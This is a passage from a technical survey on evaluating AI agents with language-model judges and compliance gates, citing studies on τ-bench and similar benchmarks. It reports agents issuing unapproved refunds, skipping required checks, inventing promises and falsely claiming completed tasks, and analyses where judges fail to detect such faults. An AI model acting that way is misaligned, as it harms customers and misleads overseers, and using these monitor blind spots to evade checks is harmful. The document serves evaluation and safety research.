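They propose adding the missing criteria and letting a failure on any of them, or a bug note, stop the release. They expect that new criteria alone would improve the labeling of faults more than their detection. The blocking rule needs caution because stopping every conversation with a bug note would have blocked 57% of all conversations, whereas two people who independently read a sample of 80 found faults in only 15 and 9. The readers may have missed some faults, but many of the notes were probably false alarms, and the study did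 not measure the judge's false-alarm rate.

The refund agent's judge has the same gap if it scores only clarity, completeness, relevance and tone. The $640 reply could get 5 on all four, and then no threshold would stop it. To find such gaps, an auditor can list every rule in the ontology beside the criterion or other check that covers it. For each rule, the auditor should then submit an output that breaks it and confirm that the pipeline stops that output, because a failing score may not trigger any action, as the coffee agent shows.

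### A failing score that the average hides

Suppose the shop adds rule compliance as a fifth criterion and the judge scores the $640 reply correctly. Clarity, completeness, relevance and tone each get 5, and rule compliance gets 1. Under an averaging rule, the pipeline multiplies each score *s* by a weight *w*, where the weights add up to 1, then adds the results and compares the sum *S* with a threshold *τ*.

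$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad \text{release if } S \geq \tau$$

With five equal weights and a threshold of 4.0, the pipeline releases the reply:

$$S=\frac{5+5+5+5+1}{5}=4.2 \geq 4.0$$

A gate rule adds a condition. Every criterion *c* in a chosen set *G* must also reach a minimum score *m*:

$$\text{release if } S \geq \tau \ \text{ and } \ s_c \geq m \ \text{ for every } c \in G$$

If rule compliance is in *G* with a minimum of 4, its score of 1 blocks the reply, whatever the average. The table compares this reply with one that correctly refuses a refund but is rude.

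| Reply | Clarity | Completeness | Relevance | Tone | Rule compliance | Mean | Averaging rule | Gate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved $640 refund | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | Release | Block |
| Rude but correct refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 | Release | Release |

Raising the threshold to 4.3 would block both replies because they have the same mean. Giving compliance more weight would help in this case. If the compliance score is 1, its weight is *w* and every other score is 5, the weighted sum is 5 − 4*w*, which falls below 4.0 once *w* exceeds 0.25. But a reply with a compliance score of 2 would still pass unless the weight exceeded one third. With equal weights, each added quality criterion also reduces the failure's effect on the mean, and with ten criteria the same reply would average 4.6. The same problem can occur within the compliance score if it averages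 several rules, so each rule that must hold needs its own gate.

Published systems use both approaches. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) grades each criterion separately, adds up the weighted results and passes an output that reaches the threshold. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives zero to any run that fails a gate, for example by altering the project's own tests. It also has "blockers", which cap the score without reducing it to zero. A cap below the release threshold would stop an output as a gate does, but the score would still reflect some difference in quality. *CXBench* is stricter because a single failed finding of any severity fails the judge's part of the assessment.

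Code should calculate the overall verdict, because a model asked to give one may do its own averaging. In one experiment, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges five pass-or-fail criteria and a rule that one answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In all 577 cases where a judge consistently picked a winner that the rule did not support, it chose the answer that passed more criteria, although the instructions forbade deciding on that basis.

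*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that the method of combining scores hardly affects accuracy once the individual verdicts are fixed. However, all the weightings and groupings it compared allow a good score to offset a bad one, so its result gives no reason to avoid gates.

But one mistaken verdict from a gate is enough to block a good output. If ten gates each wrongly fail 2% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, together they block about 18% of correct outputs. This is a reason to reserve gates for rules that must never be broken, and to test those rules with code where possible. A minor rule about wording can stay in the average.

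## How often successful agent runs break a rule

A compliance gate is worth its false alarms only if runs that look successful break rules fairly often. Most agent benchmarks cannot show how often this happens because they score only the outcome. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking assistant that books the trip the customer wanted but takes payment without asking for confirmation, or reveals an internal code. An outcome score would count this booking as a success. Several research groups have therefore checked runs that passed on outcome against the written policy.

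### Corrupt successes

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct final state but fails at least one of six further tests. Four of these concern rules and facts: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it stated the policy correctly, whether it did what it said it had done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two ask whether it respected the customer's stated preferences and whether it answered every direct question. Each test result *I* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *U* is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success. The stricter score is their product:

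$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdot I_3 \cdot I_4 \cdot I_5 \cdot I_6$$

Every test therefore works as a gate. The researchers applied this score to three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task.

| Domain and model | Successful runs | Successful runs that passed all six tests | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
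| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A company that chose its retail agent by outcome would pick Mistral over Kimi, although Kimi had more successes that passed every test. Consistency was also lower when faults counted as failures. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a fault.

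In the corrupt airline successes, forbidden actions made up only 35% of GPT-5's errors, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Many of the other errors were false statements, which can also be violations. Kimi mostly misstated the policy, while Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. The two tests of service quality accounted for only 2% to 11% of the errors, so dropping them would probably not lower the corrupt share much.

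Every model scored 1.00 on tone in both domains, so a tone criterion could not separate clean runs from corrupt ones. A criterion for answering questions would have been little better. Mistral left a question unanswered without explanation in about 1% of its roughly 200 airline runs, or at most three runs, so the criterion could have flagged at most three of its 63 corrupt successes in that domain. Mistral scored lower on respecting preferences, at 0.74, but ignored preferences and unanswered questions together made up only 6% of the errors in its corrupt airline successes.

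GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. Besides the policy and the transcript, it received information about the correct solution, which a live quality judge would lack. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 corrupt airline successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Some of the mistaken flags arose because GPT-5 treated equivalent words, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as different claims. The review could not reveal violations in the runs that GPT-5 had passed, so the true rates may be higher.

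### Serious breaches and matters of format

*Willful Disobedience* reports an even higher rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The study used τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark that adds telecom customers. Of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. The count comes from AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each run against them.

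Much of the 83% appears to come from one formatting rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Breaches of this rule made up 449 of the 723 violations recorded across all 140 Claude runs, passing and failing. They apparently occurred in 128 of those runs. If so, only 12 runs avoided them, and at least 46 of the 48 passing runs with a violation must contain one. The study does not report how many of the 48 broke no other rule, so the share with a serious breach is unknown.

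The format fault also occurred mostly in Claude's runs. GPT-4.1 committed it 29 times and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only model to change a customer's account without a required identity check, which it did seven times. Most companies would worry far more about those seven cases than about Claude's 449.

It is unclear whether another of the tool's categories counts as rule-breaking. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received a full score for the outcome. AgentPex flagged some subjective remarks, four messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to look up the reservations again afterwards. The last flag was based on a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Checking again would have been prudent, but departing from a predicted plan is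 a violation only if a stated rule requires the missing step.

### Changes without the required lookup

An agent can also skip a required check and still get the right result by luck. Suppose the agent in the invented shop refunds a lamp without checking whether it was a final-sale item, and it turns out that it wasn't. The refund and the reply are both correct, but the same shortcut would lead the agent to make a forbidden refund on the next final-sale item.

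Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, measured how often successful runs on τ²-bench break a rule, which they call a "near miss", a term from earlier work. They took successful runs on tasks that required a change to the data and checked whether the agent had made the necessary lookups before each change. They searched the log with fixed code, so the result does not depend on how a language model read the transcript. For a standard GPT-5.4 agent with no safeguard, 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup. These are percentages of changes, not runs, so a run with several changes counts several times.

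Checking each change just before it happened did not reduce the problem. The rates were 32.5% and 47.3% with PolicyGuard, a safeguard in which a language model reads the conversation and approves or blocks each change. Kang and colleagues' own system, which tracks the conversation on a graph of the policy and tells the agent which step comes next, lowered the rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. Even with this guidance, the agent made many changes without the required evidence.

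The same measure found no near misses in telecom tasks for any of the systems. Kang and colleagues explain that the code could recognise only lookups, whereas many telecom rules concern what the customer has agreed to and the order in which the agent diagnoses a fault, guides the repair and confirms that it worked. Two of them therefore wrote a rubric for those steps. The standard agent reached the correct outcome in 79 of 160 runs, but completed every applicable step in only 28 of the 79. It completed 86.4% of the individual steps, which shows that a fairly small failure rate per step can affect most runs.

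### Prohibited actions and unfinished work

Agents break explicit prohibitions much less often. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, many newer than the models above, on 555 customer-management tasks. Each task has a contract that may specify the required tool calls, their order, the content of the reply and the final state of the records. In 165 tasks, the contract also prohibits certain actions, such as calling a particular tool or changing a particular record.

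These tasks produced 2,640 trials. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of them but fulfilled the whole contract in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failures, 644 involved no prohibited act, so a check for forbidden actions alone would have missed them. These were closer to unfinished or badly executed work. Across the full benchmark, every system's most common fault was a mismatch between the tool calls the contract required and those the agent made.

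However, the 91.2% covers only the prohibitions that the task's author wrote down, so it is not a general compliance rate. An agent that does nothing respects all of them, and in some trials the agent may never have had access to the forbidden tool. The contract also treats required steps and their order separately from prohibitions. If the invented shop's approval rule appeared as a required step, the $640 refund would count among the failures that involved no prohibited act, even though it breaks a rule.

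### Outcome scores and quality judges

Most of these studies compare rule-breaking with an outcome score rather than a quality judge's verdict, and the two can miss different errors. An outcome score might miss an invented flight number that doesn't change the database, while a judge with access to the flight data could notice it. A comparison of database records would reveal a duplicate refund that a judge could not detect from a polite reply alone. None of the studies ran a typical quality judge on the corrupt successes, so they don't show what share of them it would catch.

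The closest evidence comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who used a language model to check the agent's visible replies against the customer's instructions. Of roughly 6,400 runs on tasks with this reply check, 650 passed it but failed the contract. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice, which raised the customer's loyalty balance to 310 points instead of 155. Only the check of the records revealed the error. The reply check used criteria written for each task, so a judge that scored general clarity and helpfulness might have missed more errors.

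### The source of the labels

Several of these studies also used language models to decide what counted as a violation, and the models' reliability varies widely. Mishra and colleagues' judge agreed with two human annotators on 39.6% of 208 instances covering four rules. The annotators rejected every one of the judge's reports that an agent had failed to ask for confirmation. The high confirmation rate for GPT-5's airline labels is therefore little evidence that labels from another judge or on other rules are accurate.

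In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) had three language models label benchmark runs and took the majority verdict. They found violations in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, another version of the same benchmark. On ClawsBench, a set of office tasks, they found violations in 8 of 60 runs by GLM-5.2. These counts are not rates of corrupt success because they include runs that failed their task.

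Hua and colleagues suggest that the low ClawsBench figure may reflect a more advanced model, but the tasks and policies also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the model's effect. The labels are also unreliable, matching a human baseline in 27 of 30 sampled runs on τ³-bench and 24 of 30 on ClawsBench. The 20% error rate on ClawsBench could easily halve or double the reported violation rate of 13%.

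### The number and weight of the rules

The violation rate also depends on how finely a researcher divides the policy. From versions of the same airline policy, Hua and colleagues wrote 21 rules that code could check from tool calls, Kang and colleagues listed 43 requirements by hand, and AgentPex extracted 104 rules in its two largest categories, some of which may overlap. Suppose an agent breaks each of *n* rules in a share *p* of its runs, independently of the others. The share of runs with at least one violation is then

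$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, the share of runs that break at least one rule is 19% with 21 rules, 35% with 43 and 65% with 104. Real violations are not independent, and no agent breaks every rule equally often, but the calculation shows how much the number of rules can change the reported rate even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

The severity of violations matters as much as their number. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all violations as equally disqualifying, and propose weighting them by operational risk. A company measuring its own agent should report the violation rate for each rule separately, so that a skipped identity check is not obscured by hundreds of message formatting errors.

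## Violations outside what the judge is shown

If an agent skips a required lookup and no harm results, the reply shows no sign of the skip. A judge cannot detect a violation when the evidence is outside what it reads, even with a better model or prompt.

Suppose the agent in the invented shop handles the $640 refund twice. It gets the supervisor's approval in the first run but not in the second, and both runs end with the same reply. A judge that reads only the request and the reply receives identical text both times, so it is equally likely to flag either run. If *τ* is the faulty run, *τ*₀ the clean one and *V* the judge's view of a run, then

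$$V(\tau)=V(\tau_0)\ \Rightarrow\ P(\text{flag}\mid\tau)=P(\text{flag}\mid\tau_0)$$

By chance, the judge may flag only one of the two, but on average it cannot flag the faulty run more often. This limit applies to any model, but not to a judge that can look things up for itself, for instance in the shop's approval records.

### Paired discrimination

A catch rate can hide this problem, because a judge that flags many runs will flag many faulty ones. Paired discrimination corrects for that. The tester copies a clean run, puts one fault into the copy and submits both runs to the judge separately. Over *n* such pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean original:

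$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

This score is the judge's flag rate on the faulty copies minus its flag rate on the originals. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

The following five pairs are invented. Each original is a refund above $500 with a supervisor's approval, and each copy lacks the approval but keeps the same reply.

| Refund | Reply-only judge: original | Reply-only judge: copy | Full-run judge: original | Full-run judge: copy |
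|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, $560 | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Sofa, $900 | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Two chairs, $640 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Bed, $1,200 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Desk, $510 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The reply-only judge catches three of the five faults (60%) and the full-run judge catches four (80%), but they differ more in paired discrimination. The reply-only judge also flags three of the originals, so its score is 0. The full-run judge flags only one original, the bed, so its flag on the faulty bed doesn't count and its score is (3 − 0)/5 = 0.6.

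### The support desk experiment

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies this measure to a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and its reply may assert only what the tool results support. The software does not enforce the procedure, so the refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility.

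A fixed script that follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A second program created each faulty run by making one edit to a run of this script, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replaying the edited calls so that the tool results were genuine. It made 50 runs for each of six fault types. All 400 runs therefore had exact labels without human annotation.

Mohammadi compared five judges:

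- A rule engine applied eight coded rules to the tool calls.
- A reply-only judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, read the request and the final reply.
- A step judge, the same model, read the whole trajectory and had instructions to check each step.
- A smaller step judge used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters.
- A voting judge took the majority verdict of three samples from the 14B step judge.

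The table shows the results for the first three. The percentages are catch rates, except in the last row.

| Fault | Reply changes | Reply-only judge | Its paired discrimination | Step judge (14B) | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
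| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | 0% |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | | 33% | | 0% | 0% |

On the first four fault types, the reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals equally often, so these rates don't show partial detection. In the 151 pairs with these faults where it had also read the original, it returned the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs.

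The judge's catch rate depended on the type of request. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 escalations of orders already refunded, but none of the 50 other escalations. The faults with the highest catch rates could only occur in runs where a refund was due, and the judge often flagged those runs even when they were clean. The prompt included an instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault, so its wording does not explain the false alarms.

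Two results show that a catch rate can mislead. The 8B step judge caught 99% of the faults, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, and its paired discrimination was about zero. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge's catch rates on the four invisible fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, while its discrimination stayed at zero. A team that tracked only the catch rate would have concluded that the judge had become much worse.

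The reply-only judge caught 84% of the faults that spoil the outcome and 45% of those that leave it intact, but its paired discrimination was only +0.39 and +0.05, respectively. All of that discrimination came from the two fault types that change the reply, so separating faults by whether they spoil the outcome does not solve the problem.

### View and instruction

The reply-only judge and the step judge differed in their instructions as well as in what they read. To separate the two factors, Mohammadi ran all four combinations with the same 14B model and recorded the predictions in advance.

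| The judge reads | The judge's task | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

Telling the judge to check each step does not help if it cannot read the steps. The score of −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, where the model gave different verdicts on identical text.

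Even when the judge can read the agent's steps, what it flags also depends on its instructions. When told to judge only the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. The last two faults have little bearing on whether the reply is right. A quality judge that sees the full trajectory but scores only clarity and helpfulness could therefore miss procedural faults.

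*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar test on agents that work with patient records. Six judges with up to 120 billion parameters read 416 faulty runs and their clean originals. The results below are for faults that left the final answer unchanged, when the judges were told to check each step.

| The judges read | Paired discrimination | False alarms |
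|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The above and the tool calls | +0.46 | 39% |
| The above and the tool results | +0.81 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | 6% |

Tool calls were only half as useful without their results and still produced many false alarms. In the refund case, a call to the approval tool would show that the agent asked the supervisor, but only the result would show whether the supervisor agreed. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall discrimination, and it made them worse at detecting misreported clinical values.

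Scores varied by at most 0.10 across instructions in Ghafouri's study, far less than in Mohammadi's. A likely reason is that even Ghafouri's broadest instruction asked whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, and did not limit the judge to the reply.

What the judge is shown also matters when the model is much stronger. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) tested several verifiers that used GPT-5.6 Sol on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs. A judge that read only the request and the final reply scored −0.17, and +0.71 when it also read the full trace. A second judge, which could inspect the final files and data, scored +0.09 without the trace and +0.67 with it. Sauron, the researchers' own system, checks claims against both the trace and the final state, and scored +0.95. Each verifier received a criterion aimed at the behavior under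 test, so a general quality judge would probably do worse with the same evidence.

Even a complete trace may not be enough for a judge to detect a violation. In one group of faults, a tool reported a change that was missing from the final data. The first judge scored −0.20 on these faults with the full trace. The second could read both the trace and the data but still scored −0.10, so access to the evidence did not ensure that it compared the two. To check a refund, for example, a judge may need the payment record as well as the tool's success message.

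### Promises in the reply

The step judge's main weakness was in the text that the customer reads. For the sixth fault type, Mohammadi's program added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. The judge had the reply, all the tool results and the rule that replies may assert only what those results support. It caught the invented promise in only 9 of 50 replies. It caught all eight offers of a €10 voucher as an apology, but only one of the 42 replies containing the other three promises.

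One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

Sampling the judge three times and taking the majority vote did not help. This method caught 8 of the 50 promises and took three times as long. In 32 of its 42 misses, none of the three samples flagged the run.

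The clinical judges had a similar weakness. When they were shown the full trajectory, misreported values were the hardest faults for them to detect, with a paired discrimination of +0.45. Builders therefore can't assume that a judge that checks the steps also checks the reply. A separate call could compare each claim in the reply with the tool results, although Mohammadi did not test this.

### Faults without a coded rule

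The rule engine caught every fault of four types and no faults of the other two types. It could not catch invented promises because none of its eight rules checks the reply. It missed the redundant order lookup because that call used a valid order number and no rule required the agent to read the policy at that point.

Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 redundant lookups and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, as expected, since the same script produced them. In a separate test of 60 runs with a model as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original check. In most of these, the agent had escalated the case more than once. In 17, it had escalated without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires that check only before a refund, so the rule was treating one acceptable sequence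 as the only one.

### Precision when faults are rare

The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the sample is small, so its true false-alarm rate may still be too high for a gate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. A judge with a true rate of 3.6% would raise no false alarms in 100 clean runs about one time in forty.

That uncertainty matters most when faults are rare, because nearly every run is then a chance for a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really faulty. If *π* is the share of runs with a fault, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

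$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs are faulty. The step judge's overall catch rate is 86%, so it flags about 43 of the 50 faulty runs. If its false-alarm rate is zero, every flag is correct. If the rate is 3.6%, it also flags about 34 of the 950 clean runs, and precision falls to 55%. Mohammadi's data are compatible with either false-alarm rate. The voting judge had one false alarm in 100 clean runs, which lowered its estimated precision to 82%. The reply-only judge's precision was 9%, so about ten of every eleven runs it flagged would be clean.

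To show that precision is at least 90% under these conditions, a tester would need to show that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.5%, which would take roughly 740 clean runs without a false alarm. A much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable when faults are common. If 27% of runs were faulty, as Cao and colleagues found among GPT-5's successes, precision would be about 90% even with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

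Other studies report similar drops in precision. For the strongest of the clinical judges, Ghafouri estimates that 63% of warnings would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented citations, assumes that 2% of citations are false. At that rate, one in six flags from the most precise language model would be correct, and fewer than one in thirty from the least precise. Since each rule in an ontology has its own violation rate, a judge could be precise enough to block outputs under one rule but not another.

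### Code that reads the application's state

Another way to find violations the judge isn't shown is to read the result directly from the software. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks for agents that operate desktop programs, with code that inspects files, databases and settings after each run. They compared this code with a language-model judge on 120 completed tasks, using the same checklist for both. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

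The code agreed with human reviewers on 113 of the 120 tasks, while the judge agreed with them on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2%, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

The judge's errors came partly from relying on screenshots. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into one cell. The sheet looks almost right in a screenshot, but code can read each cell. In tasks with a command line, the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view.

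However, the checkers' code needed considerable repair to reach that result. In 450 trial runs, the checkers disagreed with a language model's assessment 159 times, and the checker was wrong in 76 of those cases. One checker looked for photo tags in the wrong database file and failed four criteria that the agent had met. An automatic process repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 comparison tasks, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with humans from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without the repairs, the checkers would have been only about six points ahead of the judge, and a language model had helped find the errors.

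The choice of tasks also favored code, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. The gap also depends on how well a team builds its judge. The system in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) wrongly passed only 1% of failed runs in one dataset and 8% in another.

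Checking code in other benchmarks is also sometimes wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 10.7% were actually successes and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checkers written by language models, about a third of the 222 checkers in one batch rejected every case, including the correct ones.

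Like other outcome scores, checks of the final state also miss skipped steps that don't affect that state. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's original grader checked the orders the agent placed but not the lookups before them. It passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check.

### Planted faults and small models

The argument about identical views applies to every model, but Mohammadi's other figures are specific to two small models, one support desk and faults planted one at a time. The injector set the share of faults that left the reply unchanged (200 of 300), so that share doesn't measure how often real violations are invisible. In 75 of those runs, the reply stated the authorised amount although the agent had refunded more. This mismatch gave the step judge an extra clue that real runs may not contain.

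Natural faults can be harder to catch than planted ones. In the 60 runs with a model as the agent, the automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written as if the matter were settled, whereas the planted early stops ended with a holding message. The sample is small, and the same model served as both agent and judge.

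*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares the two kinds of fault more directly by having twelve models review hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. Planted faults can therefore make a judge look better than it is, even when the test includes clean originals.

Tests that use planted faults also need clean controls to expose judges that flag too much. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) warns that a judge can match more planted defects by reporting more problems, many of them invalid. The judge that Mishra and colleagues tested against human annotators showed a similar pattern on policy violations. It missed only 4 of the violations that the annotators found but raised 121 false alarms in 207 cases.

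## Asking a judge to check rules: what reliability studies show

A judge that reads the whole trajectory still needs the rules it is supposed to apply. The simplest way to supply them is in its prompt, which turns the judge into a compliance check. How well this works depends heavily on what the prompt asks. In published tests, judges detected nearly every breach of a single explicit rule in a short text, but did little better than chance at deciding whether a customer-service agent had finished its task.

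### One explicit rule at a time

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an assistant must keep following instructions, such as a 100-word limit, over a 50-turn conversation. Language models score the answers, so the researchers first tested four candidate judges. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two other models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, write two answers for each pair, one satisfying the constraint and one violating it. The judge then read one answer and one constraint, and replied yes or no.

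| Judge | Violations detected | Adherence confirmed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 98.1% | 84.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 98.4% | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% | 94.9% |

All four judges were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. They caught more than 98% of the violations but also rejected about 9% to 15% of the answers written to comply. These false rejections would be a problem in a gate, because if 5% of outputs broke a rule, only about 37% of GLM-4.7's flags would be correct.

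Some of those rejections may have been right. A model told to respect a word limit may still overshoot by a few words, and the researchers inspected only a subset of the answers by hand, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower than the table suggests. The judges might also miss more of the violations that an agent commits by accident, because those are less blatant than deliberate ones. A model told to break a word limit can do so by a wide margin.

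The researchers also selected constraints that are easy to judge. They kept only those on which three judges agreed in at least 70% of test cases, and all three judges appear in the table. The remaining constraints concern form, style and structure, so a judge can check them from the answer alone. The approval rule in the invented shop is different, because whether the $640 refund complies depends on an earlier event.

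### A full set of guidelines

Most companies would rather give the judge the whole policy and the whole conversation. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this setup with 318 simulated contact-centre conversations about flights, healthcare and insurance. The conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For each agent turn, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and decide whether the turn breaks it. The researchers produced the violations by secretly altering some of the guidelines the simulated agent followed, so they knew which turns were wrong.

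GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the domain, compared with 51% to 57% for GPT-4o and 15% to 27% for GPT-4o-mini. On compliant turns, GPT-5 named the right guideline and passed the turn about 92% of the time. But errors add up over a conversation, and it got every turn right in only 28% of the healthcare conversations, 30% of the insurance conversations and 47% of the flight conversations.

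Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by searching for altered guidelines whose violations a language-model judge missed, even when it was given the original guideline. Judges would probably catch more of the violations that occur in practice. The search may also have included some doubtful cases, since a judge will find nothing wrong with a reply that barely breaks the rule. A second judge had to confirm that the agent's behaviour had changed, which reduces this risk.

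After training on 1,400 airline examples, Qwen3-8B, a small model, outperformed the leading general models, and the improvement carried over to the other two domains. But the training and test violations came from the same generator, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of violations that generator produces.

### One question about a whole run

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave judges a much broader question. The study concerns false success, in which an agent tells the customer it has completed a task although the records show otherwise. This is the reverse of a corrupt success, where the outcome is right but the agent broke a rule on the way. Advani collected 9,876 runs on τ²-bench from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by confidently claiming it had completed the task, for example by reporting a refund it had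 never issued.

Five judges then read a sample of the runs. Each answered whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s*_F is the score of a randomly chosen false success and *s*_T that of a randomly chosen true success, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_F>s_T)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F=s_T)$$

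Suppose two false successes score 0.2 and 0.6, and two true successes score 0.1 and 0.4. Pairing each false success with each true success gives four pairs. The false success scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A judge that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1, and one that scores at random gets 0.5 on average. The measure needs no threshold and does not depend on how common false successes are.

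The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Judges given a checklist for verifying tool results and confirmations reached at most 0.576. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, but the best of them still reached only 0.632.

Advani attributes the problem to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Removing that message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges by at most 0.08, so the wording can explain only part of the problem. Shortened evidence may explain some of the rest. Advani describes a format for the runs that cuts the arguments of each tool call at 200 characters and its result at 300. If the judges read the runs in this format, the decisive detail was sometimes missing.

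The study's result on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, is weaker evidence against judges than it appears. The best AUROC was 0.54, but the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had failed. The agent had not completed the task in either group, so a perfect judge of completion would rate both alike and score 0.5.

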